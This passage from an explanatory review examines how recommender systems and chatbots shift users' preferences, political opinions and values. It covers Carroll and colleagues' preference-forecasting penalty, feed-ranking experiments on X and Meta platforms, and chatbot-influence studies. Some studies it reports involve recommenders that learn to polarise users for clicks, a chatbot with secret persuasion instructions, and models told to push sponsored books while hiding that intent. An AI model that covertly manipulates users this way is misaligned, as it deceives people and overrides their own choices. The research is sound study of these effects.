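Carroll and colleagues tried to do this using records that platforms already keep. They propose that operators estimate how a new recommender would change its users before launching it, check whether those changes look unwanted, and if necessary train the system to avoid them.

The estimate comes from a model of how preferences develop, trained on records of past interactions. For each user, the records contain the lists of items that an earlier recommender showed and the item the user chose from each list. The model estimates the user's current preferences from the history so far, and a fixed choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list. Training compares the prediction with the actual choice. The records don't include the user's preferences, so the model has to infer preferences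 that would explain the choices.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run the model forward:

1. The model reads a user's real history and estimates their preferences.
2. The new recommender, which has never met this user, produces a list.
3. The model simulates the user's choice from the list.
4. The simulated list and choice join the history, and the process repeats for as many steps as the researchers want to look ahead.

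Repeating this many times for many users gives an estimate of how the new system would change their preferences. A variant of the method first estimates what a user's preferences were before the old recommender influenced them, then simulates the new one from that point. This matters if the old system has already pushed people to extremes, because a forecast that starts from their current preferences would use those extremes as its baseline.

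The method's main assumption is its choice rule, a formula that Carroll and colleagues specify in advance, under which people are more likely to choose items they value more. Without an assumption like this, researchers couldn't tell from the records whether a person loves westerns or picks them for another reason. When the team deliberately gave the model a somewhat wrong rule, its estimates were still nearly as good as those of a comparison method given an exact model of how the simulated users changed.

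### Safe shifts

An operator who can forecast a change still has to judge whether it is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, rather than defining harmful changes. The further a recommender takes people from these shifts, the more reason there is to investigate. They expect some false alarms, since a change can be welcome without being on the list.

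The researchers treat two preference shifts as safe. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, the baseline, is how preferences would develop if the user received random recommendations. Ideally, the baseline would show how preferences develop when a user knows about everything available and chooses freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

The distance from a safe shift measures how much less the user would have valued the same items without the recommender's influence. After two comedies, the viewer from the earlier example has a taste of (0.95, 0.32) and values another comedy at 0.95. With the original taste of (0.8, 0.6), the viewer would have valued it at 0.80, so the distance is 0.15. Suppose random films would have changed the viewer's taste to (0.6, 0.8). With that taste, the viewer would have valued the comedy at 0.60, so the distance is 0.35.

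The penalised recommender's reward is the sum of all three values. The comedy scores 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 = 2.35. The western with jokes in it scores 0.82 for the viewer as they now are, 0.96 for the original viewer and 1.00 for the one who saw random films, for a total of 2.78. The penalised recommender would therefore show the western, whereas an ordinary one would show the comedy.

Random recommendations are a convenient baseline, but they aren't neutral because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. A service that stocks mostly crime series would treat a drift in taste towards crime series as natural. Dean and Morgenstern also cite a proof that, under their own update rule, showing everyone the same randomly chosen content eventually splits a population into two opposed camps. If people changed this way, the method would count some polarisation as safe. Later work has kept the idea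 of a baseline but changed how it is used. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes giving a system a fixed budget for how far it may move someone.

### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. Preferences were points on a circle, and most users began near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The simulated users shifted their own preferences towards ones that the content they expected to see would satisfy. The model learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each.

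The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by their current preferences, their initial preferences and the baseline trajectory. In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted systems consider one step at a time, and the others use reinforcement learning over the whole period.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Baseline | Sum |
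|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by drawing users to a single region of the circle. By the end, they enjoyed items that they would, on balance, have disliked at the start. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

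The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%, which left the penalised long-term system below even the ordinary short-sighted one. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The short-sighted system with a penalty looks like a better compromise, since it beat the same system without one on all three measures. Its higher engagement may be a fluke of this set-up, though, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

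An operator couldn't let a possibly manipulative system train on real users, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model. The penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52 while engagement fell by 14%. But the learned model overestimated how well the system without a penalty did. It put the sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and the value by the baseline at 1.48 when it was really −1.83. An operator could therefore use the model to find out which of two systems was safer, but one who looked only at its estimates for the unpenalised system might have thought that system harmless.

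Carroll and colleagues also define preferences narrowly in this test, as whatever explains a person's choice at a given moment, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences. A penalty of this kind could protect a viewer's taste for westerns but miss a change in how much they care about their family.

### Later work and real records

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the whole method on a real platform's records. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) comes fairly close. It proposes separate scores for manipulation and preference shift, and applies them to several recommendation algorithms using invented and real-world data. It found that an algorithm can get a high click rate without having learned what users originally wanted. But old records can't show how a person would have responded to a different list, so a model still has to predict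 those responses. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) mentions a 2023 study that used data to identify the causes of preference change, but that study dealt mainly with causes outside the recommender.

Ordinary records of user behavior are a poor basis for learning how recommendations change people, because the recommender selected what each person saw. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes this problem in several public datasets, where an item's click rate depends on both its appeal and how prominently the platform displayed it. One dataset, KuaiRand, includes videos that the platform inserted into feeds at random, which helps separate appeal from prominence, but its viewing histories still come from the normal feed.

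*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms also record what they could have shown a user but didn't, and how likely each option was to be shown. Because many recommenders already include some randomness, each record amounts to a tiny experiment. With enough records, researchers could estimate the effects of what people see without running a separate trial. Platforms can also randomise deliberately. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix experiments, in which certain titles were boosted, to help check a model of what people choose to watch. Estimating how recommendations affect taste would also require checking what the same people choose later, under identical conditions.

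Someone's feed can also change lastingly without any change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a platform temporarily showed some users more of one kind of content. Their feeds stayed different afterwards. According to the paper, the recommender had underestimated how much these users liked such content and had rarely shown it, so there was little evidence to correct the estimate until the experiment. A model trained on these users' records might wrongly treat the change as a shift in taste caused by a few weeks of exposure.

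*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that much apparent preference change may be people finding out what they already liked. It shows mathematically that people learn most about their tastes by trying one good at a time, while only seeing goods together can keep them mistaken. If a service shows a viewer only funny westerns, for example, the viewer may never learn whether they like the western elements or the jokes. On this account, a recommender could steer someone's choices for years without changing what they would like if they knew more.

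Other researchers have replaced the simple formulas with language models that play users. *SimUSER* (2025) had fifty of these simulated users scroll through a service that offered only action and horror films. They came to rate these genres higher, especially after more than twenty pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the exposure effect in psychology. But a language model given a long history of horror films may simply infer that it is playing a horror fan, so the result is better evidence of how the model continues a role than of how viewers' tastes change.

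In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on a neuroscience theory that distinguishes impulsive from deliberate choice. They paired a recommender that maximises engagement with a second module that discourages very long sessions. This combination reduced addiction-like behaviour without reducing engagement. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, protecting users lowered engagement by 30%, and the difference is another reason not to expect either result on a real platform.

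### What simulated users can establish

One objection to all these simulations is that the researchers built in the effect they found. The users in the tampering study became more partisan because a line of code made them so. Carroll and colleagues gave the circle two regions where users became more predictable, and they acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a system would act on the incentive.

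Small choices in a simulation can affect its results as much as large ones. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe spending months trying to reproduce an earlier simulation, which had found that recommenders make similar users behave more alike than an ideal system would. The original team had measured this by pairing users whom the algorithm considered similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users whose true preferences were similar, which seems just as reasonable. The two versions differed by one line among hundreds, but by this measure two of the algorithms made users less alike than the ideal system did.

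But Winecoff and colleagues also defend simple simulations, provided that researchers use them to isolate a mechanism. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a mild preference for neighbours of one's own kind is enough to divide a city. Real cities are far more complicated, but the model showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's tampering study could be defended in a similar way. They programmed the simulated users to become polarised by opposing posts, but they didn't program the recommender to sound out users, provoke them and then satisfy them. A standard learning method found that strategy with clicks as its only reward. On this view, the simulations show that the incentive exists, but not how large it is.

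That reply is too small a concession, because the incentive exists only if the effect is large enough. In the example with the strong-left user, each right-wing post multiplied the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by 1.1, and polarising the user raised the expected total from 12 clicks to 18. With a factor of 1.02, showing even one right-wing post would lower the total to 11.9, so a system that learned perfectly would not polarise the user. Similarly, the film service's three poor sessions produce a net gain only if they raise later sessions from 0.6 points each to more than about 0.69. Simulations cannot establish whether the effect on real people exceeds such thresholds, because that depends on how much a few weeks of recommendations actually change them.

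## Field experiments on feed ranking and political attitudes

Experiments can measure how much a feed changes real people because random assignment provides a baseline that ordinary viewing records lack. Most of the large experiments have measured political attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. About 85% said they mostly or always did.

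Before the study, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one, which is X's default. The assignment therefore created two experiments, switching the algorithm on for about half of the first group and off for about half of the second.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People who switched from the chronological feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on it to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

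| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-favoured issues put first | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Using X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

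The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for the issues and 0.8 to 10.2 for the investigations. But an index that combines all the questions on policy and current events also moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004), so the result doesn't depend on chance shifts in a few questions. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

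The researchers detected no change in people's party identification or in their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

When people switched the algorithm off, the combined index moved only 0.02 standard deviations to the right, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 implied by the reported P value. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

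### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them after they leave the algorithmic feed. Suppose a woman follows 200 accounts, 16 of them conservative. The algorithm shows her posts by conservative activists, who tend to post a lot, and over seven weeks she follows eight of them. If she then returns to the chronological feed, it will still include posts from all eight.

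The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Among 556 people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, conservative accounts appear to have made up 11.7% of the accounts followed by those who switched to the algorithm and 8.0% for those who didn't. A chart in the paper labels the figures this way. The paper's text instead describes them as the chance of following any conservative account, but the margin of error is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in so small a group. The entire increase in activists followed came from conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

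At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of participants who had switched to the algorithm. This evidence is weaker, because only 599 participants ran the browser extension that recorded these feeds, and most of them had probably started on the algorithm.

Another experiment supports the idea that following an account can change opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with incentives to get young American adults to each follow five video creators during the 2024 election campaign. People who followed progressive creators moved to the left on policy. So the effect can go in either political direction, depending on whom people follow.

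But nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers infer that its effects last by comparing two different groups of people. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Weighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but weighting can't adjust for traits nobody measured, such as a wish for control.

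People may also keep an opinion, such as that the Trump investigations are unfair, without seeing activists repeat it in their feeds. To test whether newly followed accounts sustain the shift in opinion, researchers could switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks and then back, and hide those accounts from a random half of the users. If the accounts sustain the shift, it should fade faster in that half.

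### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Meta took part in the research, which had about 40,000 volunteers according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*.

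Figures in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) imply that people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. Yet after three months the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

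A related experiment left the algorithm on but reduced how much people saw from their own political side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For the treated group, Facebook ranked all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning lower, including posts unrelated to politics. These sources supplied 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of the eight attitude measures, which included hostility between the parties and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

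These results are compatible with the X experiment, mainly because the chronological-feed study only switched the algorithm off for people who were already using ranked feeds. Switching it off on X also changed nothing. The Meta studies couldn't measure how an algorithm affects people who are new to it. Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, noted that boosting some content might have a stronger effect than reducing it.

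The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' feeds on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. On X, the share was about half under either setting, though the two research teams used different classifiers. A change in ranking therefore has less political material to reorder on Facebook than on X.

Neither the X experiment nor the Meta experiments found a change in hostility between the parties, so their results agree on that point. The shift on X was in opinions about current issues. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about the size of the shift on X, so their experiment might have missed an effect that large.

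All of these experiments change the feeds of a few people and leave everyone else's alone, so they can miss effects that reach people through other users' posts. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one of the researchers' own explanations for their null result is that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends who were using the algorithm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from ranking what kind of post gets attention, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Treatment and control groups draw on the same supply, so comparing them can't detect this change.

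Feed ranking may affect the debate as a whole even when no individual's attitudes change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study that revisits the X experiment, found that a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated. This result comes from a model, though, and nobody has switched a whole platform's feed for an experiment.

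### Changing the ranking on purpose

Other researchers have designed rankings to change how people feel about the other party. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the "For You" feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

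A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week it moved polarizing posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

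The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The rearranged feeds also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling over the week.

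The two effects are nearly the same size, although the first group saw 91% fewer polarizing posts and the second saw only 23% more. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the second group would have cooled by about half a degree. That is still within the margin of error (0.2 to 4.8 degrees), so the experiment shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. It also can't show whether the effect lasted beyond the following day.

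Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. This is good for the experiment, since people who don't know what a researcher changed can't easily give the answers the researcher wants. It also means a feed can shift someone's feelings about millions of other people without that person noticing.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last longer and extend to other platforms. They chose three ranking methods through a competition, added two of their own, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five methods or to a control group. A browser extension applied the assigned method to Facebook, Reddit and X on participants' computers for six months around the 2024 election.

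| Method | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
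| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied leanings | −0.044 |

Together, the five methods reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they became less warm towards their own. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party, so their figure of 2.1 degrees is not directly comparable.

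The effect is very small, and with ten main outcomes, one of them could easily pass the usual 5% test by chance. But all five methods had effects in the same direction. The extension also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the change for everyone might see a larger effect, particularly if people who post for an audience adapted to it. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

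An effect this small would also have been hard to find in the 2020 experiments. The smallest change in polarization that the chronological-feed study could reliably detect was about 0.03 standard deviations, slightly larger than the change in the Challenge. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other, since the 2020 experiments may have missed an effect of roughly this size.

Reducing hostility had little effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, however, mostly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Add News was also one of the two methods that reduced polarization. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that some of the added posts may have replaced ones people wanted.

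A designer who uses Add News is therefore changing people in a way many would welcome, while serving their immediate preferences a little less well. The participants had agreed to join an experiment, but they hadn't asked for a feed that would make them less hostile. A platform that adopted one of these methods by default would be choosing such a feed for all its users.

### Tailoring to the person, or a slant for everyone

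The X experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't fully separate two explanations for the shift in opinions. The algorithm may learn each person's political leaning and show them more material that matches it, or it may favour the same material for everybody.

The posts people saw suggest both tailoring and a slant common to all users. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic feed. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. An algorithm that only tailored would have lowered the share for Democrats, so this is evidence of a common slant. The earlier comparison of X's feed with users' stated values also suggested that the algorithm favours certain values for everyone. But the algorithm favoured political activists more strongly when they were on the user's own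 side, which is tailoring.

The changes in opinion are harder to interpret. A slant that was the same for everyone might still have moved Republicans and independents more than Democrats, who were less open to conservative arguments. Tailoring could also have moved Republicans to the right, but it should have moved Democrats to the left as well, and there is little sign of that. This is only weak evidence against tailoring, because some questions left Democrats almost no room to move. For example, hardly any of them initially thought it unacceptable to investigate Trump.

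An algorithm can slant many users' feeds the same way without anyone having a political aim. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be conservative in this setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research that found a tilt to the right on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. In another country or year, promoting engaging posts might favour the left.

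X could separate the explanations by adding one more group. Some chronological users would switch to the normal algorithm, some would switch to the same algorithm run on an average user's history instead of their own, and some would keep the chronological feed. Any shift in the average-history group relative to the chronological group would measure the common slant. Any further shift in the normal-algorithm group would be due to tailoring.

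The 2020 experiments roughly show how much Facebook's ranking tailored feeds to people's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people saw with the algorithm and 48.1% without it, so most of the like-minded material came from the friends, groups and pages people had chosen. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded material by a third, a much larger reduction than removing the algorithm produced, and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

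If a slant common to all users caused most of the effect on X, then personalisation itself is not the main danger, and a system that adapts to values could even help by letting users replace the operator's weights with their own. But such a system could have a slant of its own. If its language model scored posts about tradition slightly too high, every user who gave tradition a positive weight would get more of it than they asked for, and this might show up as a change in the average user.

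If feeds affected people's values mainly through tailoring, a system that measured those values more accurately could have a stronger effect. Someone who cares about tradition would see more posts praising it and might become more committed to it, while a neighbour who cares about tolerance might move the other way. If half the users moved up by 0.1 standard deviations on some value and the other half moved down by 0.1, the average wouldn't change. To detect these changes, researchers would have to compare each person with their own starting point, and with similar people who had a different feed.

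The deliberate re-ranking experiments can't show which is more likely, because they applied one rule to everyone in a group and none tested a feed that follows each user's own values. They do show that such a rule can change how people feel about the other party.

### Opinions are not values

The X experiment changed people's opinions about a war, some criminal cases and current issues. People can change their minds about such things without changing their values. For example, a woman may start to rank crime as the most important issue after seeing many burglaries in her feed, even though safety matters as much to her as it did before. Likewise, someone can lose faith in Zelensky after reading claims that he is corrupt, because they have always cared about honesty.

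Partisanship didn't change, which suggests that deeper commitments shift less, at least over seven weeks. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) proposes that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change. That seems plausible, but party identity isn't a value in Schwartz's sense either, and people can keep the same party for life while coming to care less about tradition.

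None of these experiments reports a change in basic values, and a small one would be hard to find. If a feed moved a value by 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the shift in opinions found on X, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if everyone also filled in the values questionnaire at the start.

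## Conversations with AI and shifts in users' value priorities

A recent experiment with chatbots reported on people's basic values, which none of the feed experiments did. Conversation matters because a chat-based recommender, like the film recommenders trained to respect phobias, learns a person's sensitivities from what they say, and it also replies. A viewer whose mother has just died might ask for a film without hospital scenes. A settings page would store the request, but a chatbot might suggest a story about someone starting a business, or reply that sad films help some people grieve. Either reply could change what the viewer wants as well as help them work it out.

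### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade people changes which values they put first. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, each involving a conflict between a person's own interests and those of people close to them. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and the city they and their partner like. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half the rent and looks after a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

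After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered 19 of the 57 questions in Schwartz's values questionnaire, one for each value, with new questions each time. They worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Without naming any values, the researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything or argues for a value. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

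The main measure was a difference between two averages:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

Personal values here are openness to change and self-enhancement, and social values are conservation and self-transcendence. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal values and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, close to where all the groups began.

Participants' personal focus rose more than the control group's after the conversation, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, barely changed.

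By the third dilemma, the chat groups differed from the control group by only −0.06 to 0.08 points. That task took about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11 while the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The chat groups may therefore not have fully returned to their starting scores. The reported P values also imply a margin of error of about ±0.26 points, so a small lasting effect is possible.

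It isn't clear why three different models shifted people's priorities in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits, which found that commercial models favour the priorities of Western, educated and rich societies, including achievement and autonomy. This explanation is plausible, but the control group also spent about four minutes less on the task, and its text added nothing new to the dilemma, whereas a live model could. Scoring the models' messages for the nineteen values, as researchers did with posts on X, would show whether the messages focused on success.

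Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their value priorities shifted. Their ratings on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trust, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could easily be chance. The sample of 150 people may have been too small to reveal a weak link. Still, a company that relied on satisfaction surveys to detect this kind of influence would probably miss it.

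Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, yet their advice did not become more alike, so comparing what they wrote wouldn't reveal this influence. People also vary in how sharply they separate their most important values from their least important ones. At the third dilemma, but not earlier, this variation had shrunk in the chat groups relative to the control group, partly because it had grown in the control group. A group's average can evidently return to normal while its members still differ from one another less than they would have without the conversations.

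### What a brief shift can still affect

People usually ask for advice while they are making up their minds, so even a brief shift in their priorities could affect what they decide. Someone might discuss a job offer with a chatbot and accept it that evening, before their priorities return to normal the next morning. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that the values active at the moment of choice predict it best. However, they didn't score whether participants' advice favoured the personal side of each dilemma, so their experiment can't show that the shift changed any decision.

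A brief shift in values could also have a lasting effect if a system records it. Suppose a user of the value sliders normally rates caring at 4.8 and achievement at 4.4. After a chat, achievement rises by 0.55 to 4.95, while caring stays the same. A recommender that built the user's profile at that moment would put achievement first and rank the founder's post about selling a company above the nurse's post about a frightened patient. The user's priorities might return to normal within minutes, but the stored profile would keep ordering their feed until somebody corrected it. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or separately from it, or checking them again later.

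If a viewer chats with a film service every evening before choosing, the shift could also affect each choice, even if it disappears in between. The experiment lasted one session of about half an hour, so it is unknown whether such shifts would build up or weaken as people got used to the chatbot.

### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot with secret instructions to change people's minds. They built the service themselves, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks as an ordinary assistant. People who already had an AI assistant could import a summary of the information it had about them. With 1,422 of these users, the chatbot then spent eight weeks arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did this in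 a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject was relevant.

The other users had the same chatbot without the secret instruction. As part of the final survey, about 510 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, opinion shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is within the margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7), but the effect of covert argument on the full three-question scale is just distinguishable from zero.

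The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

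Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those with one in the seven days before it. This is only weak evidence of fading, because these people differ from the rest in what they talk about, but it is consistent with the fading that Rahman and colleagues found. The 21-point shift may fade too. Velez and colleagues measured it right after the conversation and dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved users' views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained after three weeks.

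A general assistant has fewer opportunities to promote something than a recommender does, which gives its users more protection. Few people bring up basic income with an assistant, but every conversation with a book or film recommender is about what to read or watch, so a recommender designed to promote something could do so each time.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular ebook readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows the average percentage of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

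| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

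Talking with the model made little difference to people's choices unless it had been instructed to persuade them, in which case the difference was large. People weren't obviously unhappy with the result, since those the model had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. Learning about the sponsorship afterwards lowered that share by only about five percentage points. But this was one choice in one session, so it doesn't show whether anyone's taste in books had changed by the next time they chose one.

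The models persuaded users in large part by making the alternatives sound worse. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model attached caveats and warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This is a problem for recommenders that respect users' sensitivities, because they are supposed to give warnings. A viewer who is told that a film "may be upsetting" can't easily tell whether the warning is meant to protect them or to steer them towards a different film.

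Shifts in users' values may last longer when a chatbot argues for a position than when they are a side effect of thinking aloud. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. Where it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and stood at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after neutral chats about other cases, although participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

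The title overstates this result. Participants rated the same cases each time, so the experiment found lasting changes in their verdicts on those cases, and someone can judge one manager more leniently without caring less about fairness. The chatbot also argued for leniency only when the first rating was high, and high ratings tend to fall the second time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would be more convincing.

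### Training on users' approval

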